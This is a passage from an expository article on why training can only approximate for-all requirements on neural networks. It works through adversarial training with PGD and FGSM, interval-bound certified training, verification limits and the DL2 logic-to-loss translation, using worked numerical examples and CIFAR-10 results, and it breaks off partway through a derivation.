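# Approximating for-all guarantees with search during training, and where the approximation fails

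## What does a for-all requirement demand, and why can training not test it directly?

A for-all requirement is a statement that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a controller might be required never to advise "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is dangerously close, or a classifier might be required to keep its label for a particular photograph under any change of at most 1/255 to each pixel. Engineers place such requirements on neural networks, which are functions with a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by scoring the network's output on an example with a number, the loss, then shifting the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeating this many times.

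Each of those steps uses a particular example, and a training run gets through only finitely many of them. The requirement usually covers an infinite set of inputs, or a finite set far too large to list. Instead of checking every input, training searches for inputs on which the network violates the requirement, or draws a sample, and corrects the errors it finds. This does not establish whether the corrected network meets the original requirement.

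### One violation refutes it, and no number of passes proves it

Logicians write a for-all requirement as

$$\forall x \in X:\ \varphi(f(x)).$$

The sign ∀ is the universal quantifier and reads "for all". $X$ is the input set, $f$ is the network, and $\varphi$ is the property that its output must have. A violation, or counterexample, is an input in $X$ for which $\varphi(f(x))$ is false. The requirement fails exactly when at least one violation exists:

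$$\exists x \in X:\ \neg\varphi(f(x)).$$

One violation therefore refutes the requirement, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once on that input, but a million passes leave the property unproven for the rest of $X$. In practice, verifiers, the programs that try to settle such requirements outright, work on the second formula, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A verifier searches for a violation and proves the requirement by showing that none can exist.

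Many practical requirements take an if-then form. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write it as $\forall x.\ P(x) \rightarrow Q(f(x))$, where $P$ defines the set of inputs and $Q$ constrains the output. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental neural network version of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with ten such properties over sensor readings such as speed, distance and angle. One property requires that, for every input where the intruder is dangerously close, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", though it may advise a weak or strong turn to either side. Flinkow and colleagues note that networks trained on data alone often break properties like this, even when they are accurate on average.

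In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra considered a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit words. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ a second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing could reveal bugs in a program but never "show their absence". An image classifier has far more possible inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and even if each could take only two settings, the number of possible images would have 925 digits.

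### Average loss and worst-case loss

Some applications don't need a for-all guarantee. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes settings where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the outcome, k the delay before retraining can take a mistake into account, and T the number of decisions. Christiano aims for a total shortfall of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ relative to a model that behaves well throughout. The average shortfall per decision is then of order $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which approaches zero as T grows. The model still makes mistakes, but retraining corrects for them before they add up to much.

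The argument depends on ρ being small. If one decision can do irreversible damage, ρ is as large as everything at stake and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) train for worst-case performance because a single failure could be catastrophic in some future uses of powerful AI.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the two aims side by side. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small,

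$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ come from, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell$ is the loss. A for-all requirement concerns the worst-case loss,

$$\sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} \ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds, and it equals the maximum when some input attains it. The support of $D$, written supp($D$), is roughly the set of cases that can occur. Within the support, an input's probability does not affect the second expression. An input that turns up once in a billion draws has a weight of one billionth in the average but can determine the supremum by itself.

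The average is easy to estimate by running the network on a few thousand fresh examples and taking the mean. Uesato and colleagues give two reasons why nothing similar works for the supremum. A naive method has to search the whole input space, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of input values. It also requires knowing which inputs belong to the support and the right answer for each, but the map from inputs to right answers is what training was supposed to learn.

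### What training puts in place of the requirement

Training works around these obstacles with four substitutions, each of which can make the optimised objective differ from what the engineer wanted.

Training uses a smaller input set in place of the intended one. People want an image classifier to give the right label to every recognisable picture of a stop sign, but nobody can write down that set. They usually train it on a small cube around each training image, containing every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most some ε. If ε is small enough, every image in the cube has the same correct label as the original, so no other labels are needed. For controllers, the replacement can be much closer to the intended set. Flinkow and colleagues specify regions by lower and upper limits on each sensor reading, without reference to training data, and for ACAS Xu such a region can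 match the one the engineers intended.

Gradient methods need a loss that varies gradually, because they work by finding small changes that reduce it. A property that is only true or false doesn't show which small change would help, since almost everywhere a tiny change leaves the answer the same. The trainer therefore replaces the property with a loss that grows as the output gets further from satisfying it. When this loss is low, the property usually holds, but how reliably depends on how the trainer defined the loss and how much weight it has relative to the ordinary prediction loss.

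The supremum gives way to a search or a sample. With the first replacement in place, the target becomes what Uesato and colleagues call the adversarial risk,

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big],$$

where $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the neighbourhood of $x$. The supremum inside is still too hard to compute exactly. Training uses the loss at whatever input some search $A$ returns, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps without leaving the neighbourhood:

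$$\hat L(\theta,A)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(A(\theta,x,y)),y)\big].$$

Finally, both expectations are over $D$, but training replaces $D$ with a finite set of examples collected at some time and place. The network will later receive inputs from elsewhere, and even a perfect search around every training example would not check them.

### Why a search gives a lower bound

Whatever method a search uses, the input it returns belongs to the set, so the loss there cannot exceed the largest loss in the set. The highest loss found is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A clever search gives a higher and more informative bound than a lazy one, and neither can overshoot. In the notation above,

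$$\hat L(\theta,A)\ \le\ L(\theta)\ \le\ \sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} \ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

The second inequality holds because an average of local maxima cannot exceed the global maximum, provided the neighbourhoods stay inside the support and the labels stay correct.

A lower bound on the worst-case loss is enough to refute a requirement. If the loss is positive exactly on violations, any positive value found by the search proves that the requirement fails. A guarantee needs an upper bound of zero or less, which failed searches cannot provide, however many are run. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of the average loss and may be too high or too low. A search can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so any error makes the network look better than it is.

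Training on the search's results pushes down the lower bound that the search gives on the worst-case loss. The bound can fall because the worst-case loss has fallen, or because the network has changed so that this particular search no longer finds violations that still exist. Uesato and colleagues measure the second effect as "obscurity".

### A bump that a thousand tries can miss

A network small enough to write out in full shows how this happens. Let the input set be the interval from 0 to 1, and require $f(x)\le 1$ throughout. The network uses the most common kind of unit, the ReLU, which computes $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, builds a triangular tooth from three of them:

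$$g(x)=2\sigma(x)-4\sigma(x-\tfrac12)+2\sigma(x-1).$$

The first unit starts the climb, the second turns it into an equal descent, and the third flattens the line at zero. Squeezing the tooth to a width of 0.001, moving its left edge to 0.3 and adding 0.5 gives

$$f(x)=0.5+2000\,\sigma(x-0.3)-4000\,\sigma(x-0.3005)+2000\,\sigma(x-0.301).$$

This function equals 0.5 everywhere except between 0.3 and 0.301, where it rises to 1.5 and comes back down. It exceeds 1 only in the middle half of the bump, between 0.30025 and 0.30075. Its average over the interval is 0.5005, almost the same as that of a constant function equal to 0.5, which meets the requirement comfortably, but its maximum breaks the requirement by 0.5.

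A uniform random draw lands on a violation with probability 0.0005. A thousand independent draws all miss with probability $0.9995^{1000}$, about 61%. A 99% chance of at least one hit takes about 9,200 draws, but calculating that number requires already knowing how wide the violating stretch is.

Gradient ascent does a little better. It starts at a random point, computes the slope of $f$ there and moves uphill. If its steps are short enough not to jump over the peak, it reaches a violation from any start inside the bump, which doubles the target to a width of 0.001. Outside the bump the slope is exactly zero, so the search stays where it began. A thousand random starts all miss with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. Each step is the slope multiplied by a fixed factor. On a slope of 2,000, even a factor of 0.01 would move the search 20 units, far outside the interval. The factor has to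 stay below 0.00000025 to ensure that the search doesn't jump over the violating stretch.

The choice of loss also affects the chance of missing a violation. If the search climbs the penalty $\max(0, f(x)-1)$, which is zero wherever the requirement holds, even the lower slopes of the bump become flat. The search can then climb only if it starts at a violation, and the chance of missing goes back up to 61%. When every try in a run misses, the penalty is zero on every input tried, so training leaves the weights and the bump unchanged.

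A regular grid would be certain to catch this bump if its points were less than 0.0005 apart. A spacing of 0.0004 takes 2,501 points. But choosing that spacing again requires knowing the bump's width in advance, and each additional input multiplies the number of points by 2,501. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the grid needs about 10¹⁷ points.

### Reading the network instead of testing it

Dijkstra's answer to the 30,000 years was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. This works for the bump. The weights show that $f$ consists of straight segments joined at 0.3, 0.3005 and 0.301, so it reaches its maximum at a joint or at an end of the interval. Evaluating $f$ at those five points settles whether the requirement holds, while a thousand random evaluations probably would not.

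Joints multiply quickly. Each time the tooth function is fed into itself, the number of teeth doubles, a construction Yarotsky takes from earlier work by Matus Telgarsky. Twenty layers of three ReLUs each, sixty in total, produce 524,288 teeth. No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, treats network properties as logical sentences with quantifiers and classifies them by how hard they are to decide. For ReLU networks, checking that outputs stay within stated limits for all inputs within stated limits is co-NP-complete, so an algorithm that always did this quickly would prove P = NP. Particular networks, such as the bump, can still be easy to check.

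An incomplete verifier quickly computes an over-estimate of the range of possible outputs. If the estimate is tight enough, it proves the property; otherwise the result is "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases, which in principle always produces an answer but in practice often hits a time limit first. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as difficult to verify in practice. The largest network in the field's annual competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, since some of the properties set for that network let only a single pixel vary, and the organisers still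 describe neural network verification as "an open problem". Transformers, the design behind current language models, appear in one of the competition's image benchmarks in a cut-down form with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

That benchmark allows a verifier up to 100 seconds per image and uses images chosen because neither a strong attack nor a simple proof method had settled them. This is far too slow for training. At 100 seconds per image, one pass through the 50,000 training images of the benchmark's dataset, CIFAR-10, would take 58 days, and training makes many passes. Every parameter update also produces a new network, to which the previous proofs no longer apply.

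## How does robust optimisation search for the worst input, or bound it?

Robust optimisation is the study of decisions that do best in the worst case within a stated set of cases. Abraham Wald gave statistics a version of it in 1945, in a paper on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. A statistician who follows Wald picks the rule with the smallest expected loss in whichever state of the world is worst for that rule. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same idea to neural networks. Their objective is

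$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here δ is a change to the input, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all those that alter each pixel by at most ε. ρ is the adversarial risk from the previous section. The inner maximisation attacks a fixed network at one example, and the outer minimisation trains the network on whatever the attack returns. If the inner maximum at an example is close to zero, no allowed change to that example can fool the network.

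The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so adversarial training approximates it with a search, which gives a value at or below the maximum. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on it.

### One large step or several small ones

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to try both approaches by hand. Let each input range from −1 to 1, so that the input set is a square around the point (0, 0) with ε = 1, and let the output be

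$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sigma(x_1-x_2+1)+\sigma(4x_1+2x_2-1),$$

where σ is the ReLU. This function only ever bends upwards, so its maximum over the square is at a corner. The corners give 6 at (1, 1), 4 at (1, −1), 1 at (−1, −1) and 0 at (−1, 1). Suppose the requirement is that $f$ stay at or below 5. The corner (1, 1) violates it, and a search has to discover this starting from the centre, where $f$ equals 1.

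The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

FGSM treats the loss as linear. A linear loss rises most when every input moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises it, so only the sign of each slope matters. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) confirms that this single step is the strongest possible attack on linear and logistic regression. In the small network, the second hidden unit is off at the centre, and the slopes there are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. FGSM therefore moves to (1, −1), where the value is 4, and misses the violation.

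Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the input set to the nearest point inside it. For a square or a cube, it resets any coordinate past a limit to that limit. Starting at the centre with α = 0.4, the search runs as follows.

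| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

PGD begins in the same direction as FGSM. At step 2 the second hidden unit switches on and the slopes become 5 and 1, so raising $x_2$ now increases the objective. The third step adds 0.4 to both inputs and reaches (1.2, −0.4), and the projection moves this point back to (1, −0.4). The search finds its first violation at step 5 and the true maximum at step 7.

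PGD fails if it starts near the corner (−1, 1), where both hidden units are off. The slope there is zero, so PGD stays where it started. This flat region covers about 12% of the square. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a new random point each time an example comes up in training, so an example that gets a bad starting point on one pass may get a good one on the next.

### What the gradient at the worst input is good for

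Suppose the search has found the true worst input for an example. The trainer now wants to lower the worst-case loss at that example,

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The worst input moves when the parameters change, so it isn't obvious that an ordinary training step on the present one will help. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, deals with this. Its conditions are that $S$ is compact (for a set like this, bounded and including its edges) and that the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously. The rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction $h$ is then

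$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all the maximisers. If there is only one, φ has the same gradient as the loss at that one input. The trainer can freeze the worst input and treat it as a normal training example. As long as the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

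Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that the same step works at any maximiser, even if several tie. They proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. Latorre et al. (2023) showed by counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that, at a tie, a step against the gradient can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. For example, suppose the losses at two inputs are $1+2a+b$ and $1-2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters. At $a=b=0$ both equal 1. The first has gradient (2, 1), so a descent step with learning rate 0.1 leads to $a=-0.2$ and $b=-0.1$. This lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second, now the worst case, to 1.3. The average of the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step against it with the same learning rate lowers both losses to 0.9.

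Exact ties may be rare, but adversarial training probably produces many near-ties, since it pushes down the highest peak until another is about level with it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also discusses the problem and describes a remedy proposed by Latorre et al., which is to collect several adversarial examples and find the best combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, Latorre et al. found that this made training more stable and robustness rise faster early on. But plain PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a common rescaling of each layer's values), which they report current theory can't explain.

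In practice the search often returns only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem then applies to a smaller set $S'$ around that point, within which the local maximum is the global one. A training step therefore lowers the worst-case loss over $S'$, but may not lower a higher maximum elsewhere. Sometimes the step has no effect, as in an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), where the search must maximise $\max(x',0)^2$ for $x'$ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at $x'=1$, but the loss is flat on the negative half. If the search returns a point there, the gradient for the parameters is also zero and training stops.

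The smoothness condition also fails, because ReLUs put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have zero volume, so training should almost never land on one. This problem seems less serious than the other two, and they relied mainly on experiments to address all three.

### The evidence that PGD finds enough

In their main experiment, Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of PGD depends on where it starts. They took a handful of test images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as pairs of random points, but the peaks were similar in height, with no outliers. This held both for ordinary networks and for networks trained against PGD. They conjectured that no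 other method that uses only gradients would find much higher peaks, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such methods.

They conceded that the experiment couldn't rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value", but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find such maxima. If 100,000 random starts all miss a higher peak, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.003% of starts would lead to it. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, a cube with sides 99.66% as long as those of the full input cube contains only about 0.003% of its volume. A region can therefore be almost as wide as the whole input set in every direction and still receive almost none of the random starts.

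Mądry and colleagues then trained networks against PGD. For MNIST they used 40 steps and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network classified 98.8% of unmodified test images correctly. Its attack pass rate, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and around which the search finds no violation, was 93.2% against a 40-step PGD attack. The rate fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% when 20 random restarts were added. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps and a radius of 8/255. Accuracy on unmodified images was 87.3%, and the attack pass rate was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. The same network with ordinary training had 95.2% accuracy and a pass rate of 3.5% against 20 steps. Training against the search therefore raised the pass rate greatly, but each stronger attack still found violations that the weaker one had missed.

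The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. The layer had become a threshold that sets dark pixels to zero, and a pixel far enough below the threshold stays at zero under any allowed change. This is a real defence because it blocks those changes whichever attack makes them. But it wasn't sufficient by itself. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand and left out the adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image.

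Training against FGSM went much worse. At the same CIFAR-10 radius, the larger of their two FGSM-trained networks classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked images correctly but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. They attribute this to FGSM producing a narrow set of examples, which the network can overfit. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same collapse at a radius of 12/255, where an FGSM-trained network kept 80% accuracy on unmodified images but its pass rate under attack was zero. At 2/255, however, FGSM training gave 74.7%, within two points of the best method in the comparison. The loss is nearly linear in a small enough cube, so one step gets close to the maximum.

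### CIFAR-10 results since 2017

Researchers now usually report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD and needs no tuning for each network. It became the standard after stronger searches had broken many published defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public catalogue of AutoAttack results. The best CIFAR-10 model there at a radius of 8/255 dates from 2024 and has 93.6% accuracy on unmodified images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

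Most of the rise from 46% came with far more data and computation, and the basic method changed little. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% using ten PGD steps per image, 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller models to see how robustness grows with model size, data and image quality. Their curves level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

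Part of the shortfall comes from the requirement itself, which assumes that every image in the cube of radius 8/255 keeps its label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and some no longer looked like the labelled object. They estimate that this happens for about 10% of attacked test images, so human performance also levels off near 90%. The radius is evidently too large for the assumption to hold, and a network that fully met the for-all requirement would be wrong about some of those images.

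Robustness also reduces accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel reports 99.5% accuracy for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 5.9 points above the most robust model. Adversarially trained models at this radius are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

Since AutoAttack is a search, the 75.28% is only an upper limit on the true share of safe test images.

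### Bounding the output from above

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound on it. The usual method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper limits on each unit's value, one layer at a time.

In the small network above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. The first hidden unit receives $x_1-x_2+1$, which ranges from −1 (at $x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$) to 3 (at $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$). The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 3. The second unit receives $4x_1+2x_2-1$, which ranges from −7 to 5, so its output lies between 0 and 5. Adding the two intervals puts $f$ between 0 and 8.

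No input in the square can escape these limits. Whatever the input, each product of a weight and an input lies between the two values it takes at the input's limits, and a sum of terms can't exceed the sum of their upper limits. The ReLU never decreases as its argument increases, so it carries limits to limits. The same reasoning then applies to the next layer, with the hidden units as its inputs, and so on through a network of any depth. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, and inputs within $r$ of a centre $c$, the whole calculation is

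$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, and the ReLU is then applied to $c'-r'$ and $c'+r'$. This costs about as much as running the network twice, which makes it cheap enough for every training step.

The bound of 8 is safe but loose, since the true maximum is 6. The first hidden unit reaches 3 only at (1, −1) and the second reaches 5 only at (1, 1), but interval arithmetic adds the two as though $x_2$ could be −1 and 1 at once. If the requirement were that $f$ stay at or below 7, the network would meet it, but the bound couldn't prove it. Splitting the square at $x_2 = 0$ gives tighter bounds. For $x_2$ between 0 and 1, the limits on the hidden units become 2 and 5, which add to 7. For $x_2$ between −1 and 0, they are 3 and 3, which add to 6. Neither sum exceeds 7, so the requirement is proved. Complete verifiers do this kind of splitting,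 but it is too slow for training, so certified training normally uses the bound without it.

A loose bound reduces accuracy because the trainer has to alter a network that already meets the requirement. If the interval bound must be at most 7, one way to achieve this is to multiply the output by 7/8. This lowers the bound from 8 to 7 and the true maximum from 6 to 5.25, but it also shrinks the outputs at all other inputs, including those that were right before. In a classifier, the same pressure shrinks the differences between class scores that the network needs to tell similar images apart. The effect is larger in deeper networks because each layer starts from the already widened intervals of the previous one.

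For classifiers the bound goes into the usual training loss. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, where the aim is networks that keep their guarantees after compression, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{\overline{o}_i-\underline{o}_y}\Big).$$

Here $\overline{o}_i$ is the upper bound on the score of a wrong class $i$, and $\underline{o}_y$ is the lower bound on the score of the right class $y$. If every exponent is negative, even the worst combination of scores within these bounds gives the right label, which proves the requirement for the whole cube around that image.

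Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on tighter linear bounds has consistently given worse networks than training on interval bounds. One explanation they cite is that the tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder for gradient methods to reduce.

### Combining the search with the bound

The search value is too low and the interval bound is too high, and the best recent methods train on something in between. SABR first runs a search, then computes interval bounds on a small box around the point it finds instead of on the full cube. Suppose the box in the example network extends 0.2 in each direction, and its centre is kept far enough from the edges for the box to fit inside the square. A successful search puts the centre at (0.8, 0.8), where the interval bound is 6.4, much closer to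 the true maximum of 6 than the bound of 8 on the full square. If the search ends at (0.8, −0.8) instead, the bound is 4.8, which is below the true maximum. SABR's training loss therefore isn't a guarantee for the full input set, and neither is that of MTL-IBP, which is a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss. A complete verifier has to provide the guarantee after training.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also mixes the two. It uses a teacher network that has had only PGD training. The new network learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unmodified ones, while a second term in the loss pushes down its interval bound. The earlier method CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. The table gives accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and the verified rate,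 which is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network labels the whole cube correctly. Melis and colleagues took the figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark for which Mao and colleagues retuned the older methods.

| Training method | Accuracy at 2/255 | Verified rate at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Verified rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only (AD-CERT's teacher) | 88.67% | about 0% | 73.55% | about 0% |
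| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

The evidence for the PGD zeros is weak. Melis and colleagues tried only ten images for each teacher, and the verifier proved none of them within 1,000 seconds per image. With ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about a quarter, and running out of time does not mean the verifier found a violation.

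AD-CERT uses the same seven-layer design as its teacher, so comparing the two gives a fairly direct measure of how much performance is lost by training for proofs. At 8/255, the attack pass rate under AutoAttack is 42.0% for the teacher and 36.7% for AD-CERT. Adding the interval term lowered accuracy by 20 points and the attack pass rate by 5, but it allowed the verifier to prove the requirement for 35.8% of test images, nearly all of those that passed the attack. At 2/255, accuracy fell by 9 points and the verified rate reached 65.1%. The 75% in the RobustBench catalogue is a poor comparison because it comes from a far larger network with no proofs.

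The weight on the interval term has to be small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset. As they lowered the weight, accuracy and attack pass rate rose. The verified rate also rose at first, presumably because the network was classifying more images correctly, but it fell sharply below a certain weight.

At the larger radius, 8/255, these refinements have achieved little. IBP alone, the oldest certified training method in the table, is within 0.6 points of AD-CERT's verified rate. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave four methods the same automated tuning and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and verified rate. At 8/255 all four did about equally well, and IBP was among the best where accuracy mattered more. They conclude that progress at larger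 radii has stalled, though at 2/255 SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead of the older methods. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet has the highest verified rate at 8/255, 40.39%. Its design ensures that its output can't change by more than its input does.

Published figures in this field are also somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose training settings by how well they perform on the test images. When they chose settings using separate images instead, every method they checked at 2/255 did worse on the test set. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but the verified rate on new images is likely to be lower than the published one.

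## How does a logical formula become a training loss?

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues handles one property, that the label stays the same, over one kind of input set, a small cube around a training image. Many requirements have a different form. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that whenever an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, "clear of conflict" is not the worst-scoring of the five possible advisories. This property does not refer to any training example, and it holds for an input if any one of the other four advisories scores worse than "clear of conflict".

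A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a formula like this into a loss that gradient methods can reduce. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first designed for neural networks.

### DL2's rules

DL2 formulas consist of comparisons between numbers, such as two outputs of a network, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each formula has a loss that is never negative.

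| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| $t\le t'$ | $\max(t-t',0)$ |
| $t\ne t'$ | a fixed positive number ξ if the two are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $L(\varphi)+L(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $L(\varphi)\cdot L(\psi)$ |

The remaining comparisons are combinations of these. For example, $t<t'$ becomes "$t\le t'$ and $t\ne t'$". DL2 has no separate loss for "not". It pushes "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, then replaces that comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not ($t\le t'$)" becomes $t'<t$. "If P then Q" is the same as "(not P) or Q".

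Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. The loss for each comparison is non-negative and defined to have this property. "And" and "or" preserve it because "and" adds two losses, giving zero exactly when both are zero, and "or" multiplies them, giving zero exactly when at least one is zero.

For the ACAS Xu property, let $c$ be the score of "clear of conflict" and $a_1,\dots,a_4$ the scores of the four turns. The property is

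$$(c<a_1)\lor(c<a_2)\lor(c<a_3)\lor(c<a_4).$$

Suppose $c$ is 3 and the turns score 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.8. Then $c$ exceeds the scores by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the loss is the product of these differences, 0.2. Raising one turn's score lowers the loss at a rate equal to the product of the other three differences. These rates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so gradient descent favors raising the score that is closest to satisfying the property. If the scores could move freely, one step with learning rate 0.1 would raise $a_4$ to 2.9 and lower $c$ to 2.83, and the property would hold. In a real network, the step changes the parameters, which changes all five scores together. Adding "and $c\le 2.5$" to the original formula would raise the loss by 0.5, to 0.7.

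A small loss doesn't always mean a small violation. If $c$ exceeds all four scores by 0.1, the loss is 0.0001, but if it exceeds them by 10, the loss is 10,000. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, criticise DL2's theorem for covering only a loss of exactly zero. They argue that the loss never reaches zero in practice, and that the theorem doesn't explain why reducing it should help. The claim that the loss never reaches zero is too strong for a single input, since $\max(t-t',0)$ is exactly zero as soon as the inequality holds, but it is fair for the average over a training set, where a few violations usually remain.

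### From a probability to a search

DL2's training objective starts close to the for-all requirement. Let $x$ be an example drawn from the distribution $D$, and let $z$ range over a set $A$ of inputs. The aim is to find parameters θ that achieve

$$\max_\theta\ \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\forall z\in A:\ \varphi(x,z,\theta)\big].$$

This requires the property to hold for all $z$, but only with high probability over $x$. A network that violates the property around one example in a thousand still scores 99.9%. The ACAS Xu property doesn't involve $x$, so its probability of holding can only be 0 or 1.

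Fischer and colleagues then rewrite the problem twice without losing anything. Maximising the probability that the property holds for all $z$ is the same as minimising the probability that a violation exists. That probability is the average of an indicator, which is 1 if some $z$ is a violation and 0 otherwise:

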